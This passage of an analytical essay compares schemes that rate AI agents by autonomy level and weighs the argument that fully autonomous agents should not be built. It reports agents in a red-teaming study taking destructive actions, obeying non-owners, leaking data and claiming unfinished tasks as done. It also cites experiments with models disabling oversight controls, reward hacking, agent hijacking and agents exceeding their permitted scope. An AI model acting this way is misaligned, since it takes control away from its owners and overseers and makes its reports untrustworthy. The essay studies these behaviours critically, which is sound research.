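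The isolated workspace closely resembles Mirsky's fenced warehouse, which suggests Level 4. But an agent at Level 3 already has to recognise when to hand control back to a person, and a required approval doesn't show that the agent can do this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used Mirsky's scale to rate agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. It placed them at Level 2 because they could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. A coding agent with the same weakness would also be at Level 2. Its rating therefore depends on whether the rater considers the isolation of its workspace or its judgement of its own limits.

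At Level 4 in Morris and colleagues' scheme, the AI system "drives interaction" and the person gives guidance and feedback, which describes the hour or so when the agent works alone. But a person started the work, which fits their Level 2, where the system has a substantial role "only when invoked by a human". One of their examples of Level 2 is a code-generating model that speeds up programming. They call this level "AI as a Consultant", while at Feng and colleagues' Level 3 the user is the consultant, so two people could agree that a product is at the "consultant" level and mean opposite arrangements.

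Zheng and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by rating capability and permission separately. They name advanced coding agents as an example of C4, the second-highest capability level. For permission, A3 fits these agents, since at that level a person approves an agent's actions or can undo them. Zheng and colleagues' example of a reversible action is a coding agent saving changes to a shared code repository.

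The same agent, behaving the same way, is thus rated anywhere from Level 2 to the top of the scale, depending on the scheme. Some of this variation comes from how many levels each scheme has and where it draws the boundaries, and it needn't matter if one scheme rates an agent Level 3 and another Level 4. Disagreement about the top rating is a bigger problem, because "fully autonomous" is the category that people want to aim for or forbid.

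*Mind The Gap*, a paper on law and AI agents, objects to using a scale at all. It defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's output and the software that acts on it. It argues that treating autonomy as a matter of degree puts a chatbot and an agent that acts by itself on one spectrum and misses the engineering difference between them. By this definition, the coding agent is autonomous for each command it runs in the workspace but not for the merge. This is more informative than a single rating, but the definition applies to actions, so it can't be used to decide whether the whole agent is fully autonomous.

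### What the two claims mean on each scale

Critics say that autonomy levels make full autonomy the endpoint. If full autonomy means that a model writes and runs code, as in Mitchell and colleagues' table, the industry has already reached it, and a person still approves the merge. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the criticism is a prediction about product design: developers will remove every control except the off-switch. For Morris and colleagues, it is mostly a forecast about very capable systems, and for Zheng and colleagues, it would mean that companies hand over authority for whole operations. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A rapid increase in code-writing agents, for example, doesn't show that firms are giving up the power to approve what the agents produce.

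The schemes also differ on whether any fully autonomous systems exist yet. Feng and colleagues put two at Level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which tries to automate research from start to finish. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* lists no current medical AI system that fully reaches its top level.

The meaning of the opposite claim, that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, varies just as much. It would forbid both the chatbot that draws a chart and the coding agent under the table's definition, but allow both under the definition in Mitchell and colleagues' introduction. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would forbid any agent whose user can only switch it off, even a harmless one that does sums in the background, but allow an agent whose user approves every request without reading it. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger,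 writing that a Level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to make money by itself poses similar risks to a Level 5 agent that needs none.

On the ExxonMobil scale, "must not be built" doesn't quite make sense, because A5 is a permission that a company can refuse to a system that already exists. The matching rule would be that nobody should authorise an agent to work at A5, which puts the duty on the organisation that uses the agent. A rule about building could apply only to C5, the highest level of capability, and Zheng and colleagues allow people to run a highly capable system with much less autonomy than it could handle.

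### A rejection with conditions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write directly below their table of levels that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal", because it means the principal loses control. They make an exception for a system whose efficacy is "wholly contained" and whose capabilities are both "robustly aligned" and "significantly limited".

They use "efficacy" to mean an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can alter and on whether it operates in a simulation, in an environment it affects only through people, or in the physical world. An agent that can reshape a simulation gets the same efficacy rating, E.3, as one with narrow powers in the physical world. Containment in this sense means that the agent's actions have no effects outside a bounded space. They don't define "robustly aligned" or say what counts as sufficiently limited, so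 a regulator applying the exception would know what to ask but have no threshold for judging the answers.

A modified version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, might qualify as fully autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo's autonomy at only A.3, partly because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Few people would object to a version that did these things itself, because it would still only play Go in a simulation, with a single aim and no other skills.

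The coding agent would fail if the company dropped the approval step, because its code would go straight into a product that people use and its effects would no longer be contained. Even if the code never left the workspace, the agent would fail because it would still be a general programmer, without significant limits on its capabilities. Containment alone is not enough for them, perhaps because, as they mention in a footnote, safety researchers worry that highly capable agents could escape from a closed environment. Feng and colleagues are more lenient. They think the risks of a Level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment whose effects don't reach the outside world.

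The exception is hard to reconcile with the definition of A.5. A system with significantly limited capabilities can't perform every kind of task, so "all tasks" must mean all the tasks in its assigned job. On that reading, a very simple program could be fully autonomous, and the objection to full autonomy applies mainly to systems that are powerful or have wide effects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has a top level, but they state explicitly that the top is not the goal. Taken literally, the criticism that such schemes rank full autonomy as best is false of theirs. It still partly applies to the format, because the statement is outside the table and anyone who copies only the table will leave it out. The US road-safety regulator's one-page chart similarly left out the limits that SAE had placed on Level 5.

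Their note to the same sentence cites Mitchell and colleagues, who reject full autonomy without making such an exception. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two groups define full autonomy differently. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues count an agent as fully autonomous only if it can go beyond predefined constraints, so their objection to full autonomy doesn't cover an agent that can't get out of its container. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count the same agent as fully autonomous if nobody supervises it, so they need an exception to allow it.

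## The 2025 argument that fully autonomous agents should not be built

Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes tools for building agents, released their paper in February 2025 and revised it that October. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent, and that nobody should build an agent at the top of their five levels, where the model writes and runs its own code. They think "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

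Mitchell and colleagues also see no philosophical case that could offset the added risk of giving AI agents more autonomy. People often value human autonomy for its own sake, and philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and the capacity to act for reasons, but AI agents aren't known to have such mental states. Any benefit of more autonomy therefore has to come from what the agent does for people.

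### Fourteen values and three patterns

Mitchell and colleagues looked for the benefits and risks by collecting statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They sorted the statements by the abilities, benefits and harms described, and looked for recurring values. They settled on fourteen, without claiming the list was complete, and then considered how each value is affected as an agent moves up the five levels.

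They found three patterns. An inherent risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level, such as a language model's tendency to produce convincing falsehoods. An amplified risk gets worse as autonomy grows. In a countervailing relationship, more autonomy brings both more risk and more opportunity. A value can show more than one pattern:

- Flexibility, privacy, safety and security have amplified risks.
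- Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust and truthfulness have inherent risks that autonomy amplifies.
- Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability are countervailing, and equity and sustainability have inherent risks as well.

Safety worries them most, because it includes loss of life and because unsafe systems also endanger privacy and security. They accept that robots could save lives by defusing bombs or working in hazardous factories, but they worry that individually harmless actions can combine to do damage nobody planned. An agent that can use a computer's ordinary screens and menus can also delete files, impersonate its user online or spend money with a stored credit card. These actions may not set off a warning, because they look like the user's own activity. Guardrails cover only what people thought of when they wrote them, so an agent that keeps inventing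 new procedures may invent some that no guardrail covers.

Security risks grow for a similar reason. An agent often holds confidential data and connects to several systems while nobody checks each step. An outsider can hijack it with instructions to send that data out, then use the data to damage the user's reputation or finances, or to find further targets. At the top autonomy level, the agent's own code can also lead to unforeseen breaches.

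The efficiency benefits also rise with autonomy, because an agent that does more of a job saves its user more time. The paper's appendix lists "maximum possible automation" as a benefit of the top level. But a multi-step agent can also build several steps on one early mistake, and finding and fixing the resulting errors can be slow and stressful. Mitchell and colleagues say that whether autonomy improves efficiency depends on how accurate the system is. If agents become accurate enough, efficiency becomes a reason for more autonomy. Greater accuracy would weaken their safety argument less, because a competent agent can still do things its guardrails don't cover.

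### A scheme whose authors reject its top level

Mitchell and colleagues complain that people use autonomy levels too little, and never argue that level schemes make full autonomy the endpoint. Companies apply the word "agent" to everything from a chatbot that gives one reply to a customer-service system that works through many steps, and they list the failure to distinguish these as one of two views opposed to theirs. They answer that distinguishing levels clears up the confusion and singles out full autonomy as the problem. Their first recommendation is "widespread adoption of clear distinctions between levels of agent autonomy".

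"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" proposes a ladder of autonomy levels and recommends that everyone use it, but argues that nobody should build agents at the top level. It is a good counterexample to the claim that ladders themselves make full autonomy the goal. The levels help its argument by showing where developers should stop. Bradshaw and colleagues also reject full autonomy as a general goal, but they want to abandon levels, so opponents of full autonomy disagree about whether ladders help them.

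Mitchell and coauthors adapted the scale from a blog post in which three of their Hugging Face colleagues introduced a software library for building agents. Much the same levels have therefore been used both to introduce people to building agents and to help argue against building the most autonomous ones. The definitions alone don't determine whether a higher level is something to aim for.

The counterexample is weaker against critics of the format, who are concerned with how it looks to readers. The paper's table marks its levels with stars, from an empty row at the lowest level to a full row at the highest. Most people know stars from hotel and film reviews, so the fully autonomous agent, which the paper argues should not be built, has what looks like the best rating. The counterexample also doesn't count against the claim that levels steer developers and investors, who may use a scale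 in ways its creators never wanted.

Mitchell and colleagues write that the more autonomous a system is, "the more we cede human control". Shneiderman, who objects to single scales, denies that more automation has to mean less control, and his surgical robot has a high level of both. If he is right, some designs could become more automated without the loss of control that, according to Mitchell and colleagues, creates the risk. Their argument would then be strongest for agents in which more automation does reduce human control, including those that run code no person has seen.

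### What the fourteen values can show

Mitchell and colleagues collected what companies, journalists and researchers had said about agents, which is a reasonable way to find out what benefits and harms people expect. They judged for themselves how each risk changes with autonomy. They did not measure outcomes, either by giving agents at different levels the same tasks and comparing the damage or by counting accidents at each level.

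Some of those judgements differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, equity is countervailing and the risk from humanlikeness rises with autonomy, while the appendix reverses the two. The appendix also describes the lowest level as having "completely predictable outputs", although a program at that level prints whatever a language model has written, and the main text calls such models highly inconsistent. This makes the lowest level look safer, and the rise in risk steeper, than the paper's own reasoning supports.

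A bigger problem is that the levels rank control over the program, while several of the paper's examples of harm depend on what the agent can reach. The section on flexibility describes an agent that has access to a bank account and could drain it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Mitchell said she was really struck by the example of an agent that both reads its user's email and posts on social media. It could publish a private message and add invented details. Neither agent has to write code to cause these harms. If a developer supplied fixed functions for reading and posting, the agent would be at the third or fourth level. A code-writing agent in a sealed workspace with no accounts would be at the top level but could do much less harm.

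Mitchell comes close to saying this in the interview. She describes full autonomy as a spectrum, because an agent can write and run code with or without a secure environment, and she considers agents with no human constraints the riskiest. This fits the narrower of the paper's two definitions of full autonomy. She also warns that secure environments are "not bulletproof". Models sometimes call software methods that don't exist, and attackers have created matching methods, which gives them a way into the agent's code.

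The most defensible version of the claim is that risk rises with autonomy if the agent's access, task and competence stay the same. That is plausible, and it matters for a developer deciding whether to remove a restriction from an existing agent. It is a poor guide for comparing different agents, which may also differ in access, task and competence.

### "No clear benefit"

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that they find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents, but many foreseeable harms". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They list five values for which benefits can grow with autonomy, and in the appendix they list complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems as benefits of the top level. They also acknowledge in the conclusion itself that more autonomy "can offer genuine benefits in specific contexts".

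Mitchell and colleagues might mean that the benefits don't clearly outweigh the harms. To show that, they would need a way to weigh, for example, hours saved against privacy lost, and they don't propose one. Or they might mean that an agent at the fourth level can provide nearly everything people want from one at the fifth, with less risk. This is a better argument because it depends only on what the fifth level adds to the fourth. Researchers could test it by giving people useful tasks and comparing agents that may write new code with agents limited to functions a developer has approved. Mitchell and colleagues did not do this, and for software development, where writing new code is the job, the fourth level looks like a poor substitute.

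*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from August 2026, describes driverless taxis as a case in which the benefit does depend on autonomy. They could never serve the public efficiently if passengers had to specify every action, and they have to avoid accidents too quickly to consult anyone. It adds that this autonomy reduces human oversight and creates new risks. The example counts against Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim that ceding more control means more risk, because a car that had to ask permission before braking would be more dangerous. It doesn't refute them directly, since driving doesn't obviously require software to write new code, and their table would probably put the car below the top level. Mitchell acknowledges something similar about military systems in the interview, saying that automation really helps when people need split-second decisions but could do great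 harm if nobody can reliably predict what the system will decide.

### The nuclear false alarm

The paper's only extended historical example is a nuclear false alarm. Mitchell and colleagues write that in 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The argument doesn't depend on the date, but the footnote cites a news article whose headline refers to a 1979 scare at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks. American warning systems produced false alarms in both years, so the paper may have the year wrong, or it may describe one incident and cite an article mainly about the other.

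The computers in the incident gave people false information, but they had no power to launch anything, and the safeguard worked. The case shows why a person should check a machine's reading before making a catastrophic and irreversible decision, and why it helps to have a second warning system to compare with the first. It is much weaker evidence about agents that book flights or repair software, where a person can often undo a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues call human judgement essential "particularly for high-stakes decisions", and the example supports a rule for those decisions better than a rule for every agent that writes code.

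Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* covers three other close calls, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and two in 1983, and finds that in each a person showed better sense than the doctrine of the day. It also warns against assuming that people will always show such restraint. Close calls are a biased sample for judging human reliability because they include only the crises that people defused, so they don't show how often a person would make the wrong decision under the same pressure.

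### When a higher level is safer

On Mirsky's scale, a higher level can be safer. A robot vacuum at Level 2 cleans a room by itself but needs a person's help to avoid new obstacles. A surgical robot at Level 3 can stitch a wound by itself, and it also has to recognise unexpected bleeding and call the surgeon back. Here the higher level adds the ability to decide when to hand over to a person, which can make the surgical robot safer than one without that ability.

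*Agents of Chaos* is the best evidence that this ability matters. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. The paper describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. One had no tool for deleting an email, so it tried to keep a secret by disabling its entire email program, and it didn't properly check that the secret was gone. Several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

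The research team, which included Mirsky, put these agents at Level 2. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. One did so even after researchers had told it to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this dependence. The damage came from agents that had a lot of access but little ability to recognize their own limits. An agent that met the requirement for Level 3 would have been more likely to ask its owner before it disabled anything.

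This doesn't show that Level 3 agents are safer in practice, since the team didn't test any. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, so the eleven cases don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help with fake emails. The same agents would be at the top of the table by Mitchell and colleagues, because they could write and run their own scripts. The study therefore fits their warning about code-writing agents quite well, but it counts against the idea that each step up any autonomy scale adds risk.

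Mitchell and colleagues could reply that Mirsky's Level 3 adds competence, whereas their claim is about handing over control. But in some of Mirsky's examples, the extra permission itself prevents harm. Handlers rely on guide dogs to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming, and Mirsky wants artificial teammates to have a similar capacity for "intelligent disobedience". A robot that is allowed to refuse has more autonomy than one that always obeys, and it is safer for the person it guides. Higher levels are less reassuring, so risk can fall over one part of the scale and rise over another. At Level 4, disobedience might mean that a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to move explosives away from a fire, and at Level 5 it means rejecting its mission altogether.

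### Replies to supporters of full autonomy

The second opposing view in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is that people should build fully autonomous agents. Supporters say such systems would help researchers understand human intelligence and could make up for human errors and irrationality. Many also hope AGI will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and some argue that AGI would be fully autonomous by nature.

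Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone develops AGI, it shouldn't have full autonomy, because people should always keep some control. This restates their position more than it defends it. A supporter can still ask whether AGI could deliver those benefits under human control, and how much would be lost. Mitchell's interviewer told her that AGI without full autonomy seemed contradictory to him. She had just said that the two goals are "a bit at odds", since people want AGI to find solutions that nobody has thought of, while making an agent safe means anticipating what it will do. This explains the difficulty better than the paper does, but it makes AGI under human control look harder to achieve.

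*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) discusses opponents at greater length than Mitchell and colleagues do. It cites their paper in support but defines full autonomy differently, using three levels from a 1990 model of control systems. A system at Level 1 achieves objectives that people set, at Level 2 it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at Level 3 it can develop its own objectives. A fully autonomous AI is one at Level 3 without "responsible human oversight". The coding agent that fixes a bug in its workspace is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table but would probably be at Level 2 here, because a person chose its goal.

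Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments. The first is existential threat, the danger that a system able to change its goals will adopt one that harms humanity. Seven more concern misaligned values, including bias and deception that models pick up from human data, attempts to evade human control, and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The last four are security, job losses, blind trust and the growing number of AI incidents.

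They rely more on experiments than Mitchell and colleagues do. They repeatedly cite one in which advanced models tried to disable oversight controls when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This is evidence that a model can act against its supervisors, but because the researchers supplied the goal, it is only indirect evidence about systems that choose their own.

The incident figures are much weaker support. Adewumi and colleagues cite an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and climbed to more than 600 after February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT was released. They conclude that fully autonomous AI would most likely add to the number. But ChatGPT at that time answered messages, which puts it close to the bottom of any autonomy scale. More users and more press attention could also have raised the count, and neither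 has much to do with autonomy.

Their claim about weapons raises a similar question about the levels. They write that Level 2 autonomous weapons without responsible oversight are enough to create an existential threat. If so, the danger there comes from the missing oversight, and it matters little whether the system sets its own goals.

They then answer six counterarguments:

- Removing people would speed up progress. They reply that it would make people redundant and take away their sense of value.
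- Developers could make AI friendly to humanity from the start. They reply that developers already try, and that their training methods bring problems such as reward hacking.
- Companies have safety protocols. They welcome these but say that they guarantee nothing.
- Agents could coordinate with people and adopt their goals. They reply that an agent able to change its goals might stop doing so.
- A truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical. They reply that people are autonomous and often behave unethically.
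- Full autonomy is impossible, because a rational AI would never change its final goal. They reply that reconsidering goals is a mark of intelligence and that recent experiments suggest models can do it.

The fifth reply points to unethical people, but this doesn't refute the claim. The philosophers who make the claim use Kant's idea of autonomy, in which an agent is autonomous only when it acts on universal moral principles, so unethical people are not autonomous in that sense. Adewumi and colleagues would do better to say that no one knows how to build an agent that is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that the systems companies sell as autonomous don't meet that standard.

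In the first reply, Adewumi and colleagues don't dispute that removing people would be faster. They object to what it would do to the people, and in their argument about jobs they call human oversight "a humane thing to do" even where full automation is possible and profitable. Their view that people should keep a part in the work doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, so it would still apply if engineers found a way to make full autonomy safe. They hold this view as well as the safety objection, which helps explain why they reject any time limit on their position.

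They also name two works in favour of full autonomy. One, from 2023, proposes making AI fully autonomous and identifies risks in doing so. The other, from 2022, makes a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues respond by asking whose laws these would be and how anyone would check that the weapons followed them. Both works appeared before Mitchell and colleagues' paper, so neither is a reply to it. Feng and colleagues come closer to disagreeing with it directly, because they allow a fully autonomous agent in a closed environment if its developers are careful.

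### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026, AI developers reported incidents in which their own agents had exceeded their permitted scope. Commentators were already arguing about how to interpret such behaviour. In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary in Fortune, Krueger (2026) takes the alarmed view his title suggests. In *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions*, a column about *Agents of Chaos* published a week earlier, Boran (2026) recommends focusing on guardrails instead of dystopian stories.

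Agents that exceed their permissions because they misunderstand instructions may do so less often as models become more capable, but agents that do so because they are pursuing a goal and treat the limits as obstacles may get better at bypassing them. An overstep alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be true of different agents.

The incidents add evidence from real systems, which Mitchell and colleagues' paper lacked, that agents can get past the limits people set. They don't show that risk rises with each level, because nobody has compared how often agents overstep their limits rather than stay within them at different levels of permitted autonomy. They also don't show what happens when people deliberately grant full autonomy, because these agents had restrictions that failed or that the agents ignored.

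That makes a ban on the top level look insufficient. A company could truthfully say it had never authorised a fully autonomous agent and still have one acting without effective control. The incidents also make it harder to use Feng and colleagues' exception for closed environments, since someone has to confirm that the containment works before relying on it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend research on this problem, including ways to verify that an agent stays within its intended limits and can't override them. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that she expected developers to build and release fully autonomous systems without human constraints anyway. She wants safety guarantees comparable to those of differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from an analysis of a dataset. She also favours agents built on models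 trained for a single task, because a model that has learned nothing about a field is unlikely to do something unexpected in it.

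## The reply that levels only describe what systems can do

A defender of autonomy levels can accept every danger that Mitchell and colleagues list and still think the levels are harmless. On this view, a level describes a system much as a weight or a top speed does, and whether to build the system or let it run alone is a separate decision. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the best version of this reply in a 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI* for short, which they were still revising in September 2025.

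### Separate scales for capability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues measure progress towards AGI on two scales. The performance scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, an "expert" one as well as 90%, an "exceptional" one as well as 99%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The generality scale rates a system as narrow or general, depending on the range of tasks it performs at that level. Neither scale measures supervision. A system counts as AGI once it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it, because Morris and colleagues don't want legal or social obstacles to affect the rating.

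Autonomy has its own scale, from a person doing everything to fully autonomous AI. Morris and colleagues connect it to the other two scales by arguing that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them", where an interaction paradigm is a way for a person and an AI system to share work. Lower levels of autonomy "may be desirable for particular tasks and contexts", they write, even when AI has become far more capable. They add in the caption to their table that the right level "need not be the maximum achievable given the capabilities of the underlying model". Designers and users have to choose the level, weighing safety among other things.

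"Levels of AGI" gives four reasons why people might want to do a task without AI: education, enjoyment, assessment and safety. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will need to drive manually in lessons and driving tests. Some will also drive for pleasure, and others will have to take the wheel in extreme weather or when the sensors fail. Similarly, an organisation could develop AGI and never let it act alone, or only in some circumstances.

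The examples in the tables of "Levels of AGI" may support the reply even better. The paper rates the chess program Stockfish as superhuman in its narrow field, but its example of Level 3 autonomy, where the person and the AI are equal collaborators, is a player who trains with a chess program. It also rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman, and it uses protein folding to illustrate Level 4, where people still give guidance. In both fields, people were using AI below the top of the autonomy scale even though it had reached the top of the performance scale. That makes sense for chess, since a player doesn't improve by letting a program play instead.

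### How "unlocked" comes to mean "expected"

The reply works only if "unlocked" means just that people have gained an option. The word has other associations, since video game players unlock a level by making progress and then usually play it. The table by Morris and colleagues also covers more than options. One column gives the capability at which use of each autonomy level becomes "possible" or "likely", and they explain that use means successful deployment and adoption. For full autonomy they give only a "likely" stage, at exceptional AGI or superintelligence. No test of a system's abilities can show whether companies and customers will adopt it, so this column is a forecast.

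Other researchers can easily drop the qualification. Lassiter and Bent, in their 2026 compendium of agent definitions, summarise Morris and colleagues as suggesting that higher levels of autonomy "are achieved as AGI capabilities progress". "Achieved" implies that people wanted those levels, whereas they can leave an unlocked option unused. The summary is only slightly unfair, because Morris and colleagues write that the autonomy levels correlate with the levels of AGI.

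The word "unlocked" also exaggerates how much autonomy depends on capability, since a company can let a poor system run unsupervised. In 2025, Feng and colleagues put a Minecraft-playing agent and an automated research system at the top of their own autonomy scale, though neither could match 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues could answer that they mean successful use, and that they expect narrow systems to differ from general ones. But whether use succeeds depends partly on how many errors people will accept, so their autonomy levels don't only describe what systems can do.

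Their principles are similarly ambiguous. One is to focus on the path to AGI and not on a single endpoint, and they cite the SAE driving levels as a good precedent. They mean that each stage deserves attention because it brings its own risks. They conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", so full autonomy isn't the destination of this path, but it is the last row of a table they present as part of the same progression.

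They also call their approach compatible with Shneiderman's view that a system can have both high automation and high human control. But their autonomy scale would probably put his surgical robot near the bottom because the surgeon stays in charge, and the rating wouldn't reflect how much the robot automates.

### Describing, warning and ranking

The reply is more convincing for schemes that only describe how to recognise each level than for schemes that include warnings about what people lose at the higher levels or rank those levels as better.

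Mirsky's levels mostly describe what systems can do. *Agents of Chaos* used them that way to rate its agents and did not suggest that anyone should aim for Level 5. It did call the levels "ordinal", a word SAE rejects for its own levels, and it judged the agents by what they lacked for the next level up. That comparison was reasonable here, because the missing ability, knowing when to defer to a person, is useful.

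Mitchell and colleagues warn, and so do Adewumi and colleagues, since both use numbered levels to argue against the top one.

The clearest case of ranking is *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), by Feng, Jin and colleagues, a different group from the Feng and colleagues who number levels by the user's role. It divides AGI into "Embryonic", "Superhuman" and "Ultimate" levels. A Level 2 system should be ready to work "without any human intervention" on complex jobs that people do today. A Level 3 system also improves itself without people, given only a goal that may be vague. Level 3 "marks the pinnacle of AGI development", though the paper describes it as an ideal that may be unattainable.

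Their comparison table lists 17 characteristics. Level 1 has three of them, Level 2 has ten and Level 3 has all 17, including creativity, empathy and strong alignment with human values. The level with the least human involvement is therefore, by definition, also the best in every other respect. They treat the driving levels the same way, predicting that their Level 2 will bring "the end level of self-driving", when drivers no longer have to drive. But their Level 3 personal assistant offers its user several options with the pros and cons of each, so a person still makes some decisions at the highest level.

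*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes another ranking, named after a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can extract. Chojecki complains that other AI ladders are "descriptive, not operational", meaning that they give no way to measure a system's level. He sees their being descriptive as a defect, while defenders of levels offer it as an excuse.

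He scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and economic output. The autonomy score depends on how many actions an agent takes in a row without interruption. "Full AGI" requires at least 0.90 on this axis, and "Baby AGI", the level below, requires 0.75. His lowest level, office software that follows a fixed script, requires 0.95 on its scripted work, so a high autonomy score isn't enough to reach a high level. But a system can't be full AGI without one, however capable it is. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, would still call a system AGI if people kept it under close supervision.

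Chojecki also combines the axes into one index by multiplying the scores, each with its own weight, and taking a root. A zero on any axis makes the index zero, and an agent scores zero on an axis if it does no better than a baseline system. A medical assistant that matched the best specialists on nine axes would therefore have an index of zero if it paused for a doctor's approval so often that its autonomy, the tenth axis, was no higher than the baseline. Chojecki wants the formula to penalise lopsided systems, and here it penalises a design that many hospitals would prefer.

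His "delegability frontier" comes closer to the neutral description that defenders have in mind. It is a curve that gives the best quality a system can reach for each allowance of human help. If the largest allowance is ten interventions per task, an autonomy demand of 0.8 leaves an average of two. A manager could choose a point on the curve, and better work under close supervision counts as progress, as does better work without help. The frontier still favours autonomy when he summarises it as the share of autonomy demands at which a system meets a fixed quality bar, because a system gets full marks only if it meets the bar with no help.

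| Scheme | Wording | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|
| Mirsky | Level 5 has "full autonomy in all conditions" | Describes |
| Feng and colleagues | Autonomy is "a deliberate design decision" | Describes, with warnings |
| Morris and colleagues | Capability makes higher autonomy "likely" | Describes capability, forecasts autonomy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Full autonomy is "not a desirable goal", with an exception | Warns |
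| Mitchell and colleagues | More autonomy means that "we cede human control" | Warns |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Full autonomy lacks "responsible human oversight" | Warns |
| Chojecki | "Full AGI" requires an autonomy score of 0.90 | Ranks |
| Feng, Jin and colleagues | Level 3 is "the pinnacle of AGI development" | Ranks |

### A neutral description in a chosen order

Even a scheme that only describes systems has to put its levels in some order. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the principal of an A.2 system must be ready to take control at any time, and the principal's role shrinks at each later level until A.5, where the system can operate without a principal. They write that higher autonomy always requires "a reduction in the frequency and strength of external direction or oversight". An inspector could check each level's description without any opinion about whether autonomy is good,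 but the levels are still ordered by decreasing human involvement.

This order determines which changes count as moving up. An A.3 agent stays at A.3 if its developer halves its errors or makes its work much easier to check, but it moves up if the developer drops the approval step and changes nothing else. The order also means the scale ends where there is no human involvement left to remove, and that point may have little to do with where the system is most useful.

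The facts about the systems don't dictate this order. Someone could number the same six levels in reverse, so that Level 5 meant complete dependence on the principal. The descriptions would still be true, but a system would move up the scale as people took a larger part in its work. Someone else could order agents by how easily people can undo their mistakes, which would put an unsupervised agent that only edits drafts above a closely supervised one that sends payments.

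Putting levels in order doesn't imply that higher levels are better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel order theirs by the loss of oversight and still reject the top level. The order makes full autonomy look like a goal only if readers also believe that more autonomy is an advance. Feng, Jin and colleagues say outright that it is. Morris and colleagues don't, but they put their autonomy levels next to performance levels on which higher does mean better, so readers can easily come to believe it. Critics of the format are therefore right that levels give a direction, but the belief that this direction is good comes from something other than the order itself.

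### From possible to intended

Suppose a coding agent repairs most of its test bugs without help. Its developer could then let it merge its own fixes into a product. Predicting that the developer will do so requires assuming that the tests resemble the real work and that review costs more than the bugs it catches. Concluding that the developer should do so also requires considering other questions, such as whether the engineers still need to understand the code. An autonomy level supplies none of these premises, because it describes what the agent can do, not what people want it to do.

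Chojecki's paper contains a formal version of the leap. He proves that a system at his "Baby AGI" level will reach full AGI, and later superintelligence, after spending a finite amount of resources. He assumes, among other things, that the system's rate of self-improvement keeps climbing and that it never runs out of resources. He also assumes that every axis score below its threshold keeps rising by at least some minimum for each unit of resources. For autonomy, this means

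dA/dR ≥ ρ whenever A < 0.90,

where A is the autonomy score, R is the total resources spent and ρ is a fixed positive number. A system that starts at 0.75 must then reach 0.90 after at most 0.15/ρ units. With ρ at 0.01, that is 15 units.

The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes the disputed conclusion. If a company makes its agent stop for approval before every payment, the number of uninterrupted actions stops growing however capable the agent becomes. The rate dA/dR is then zero, so the theorem no longer applies. Chojecki presents the result as conditional, but he also describes it as formal support for the intuition that superintelligence is a matter of time once someone has built a good enough baby AGI. A reader could easily miss that the proof assumes nobody decides to keep people involved.

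Evaluators can also confuse ability with autonomy when they measure it. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An evaluator who measures how much an agent can do and reports the result as its autonomy has confused the two. The defence that levels only describe what systems can do is true of scales that measure ability, but readers of those scales are right to see a higher level as an achievement. The defence misdescribes scales that measure supervision, such as Feng and colleagues' user roles.

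### Four ratings instead of one

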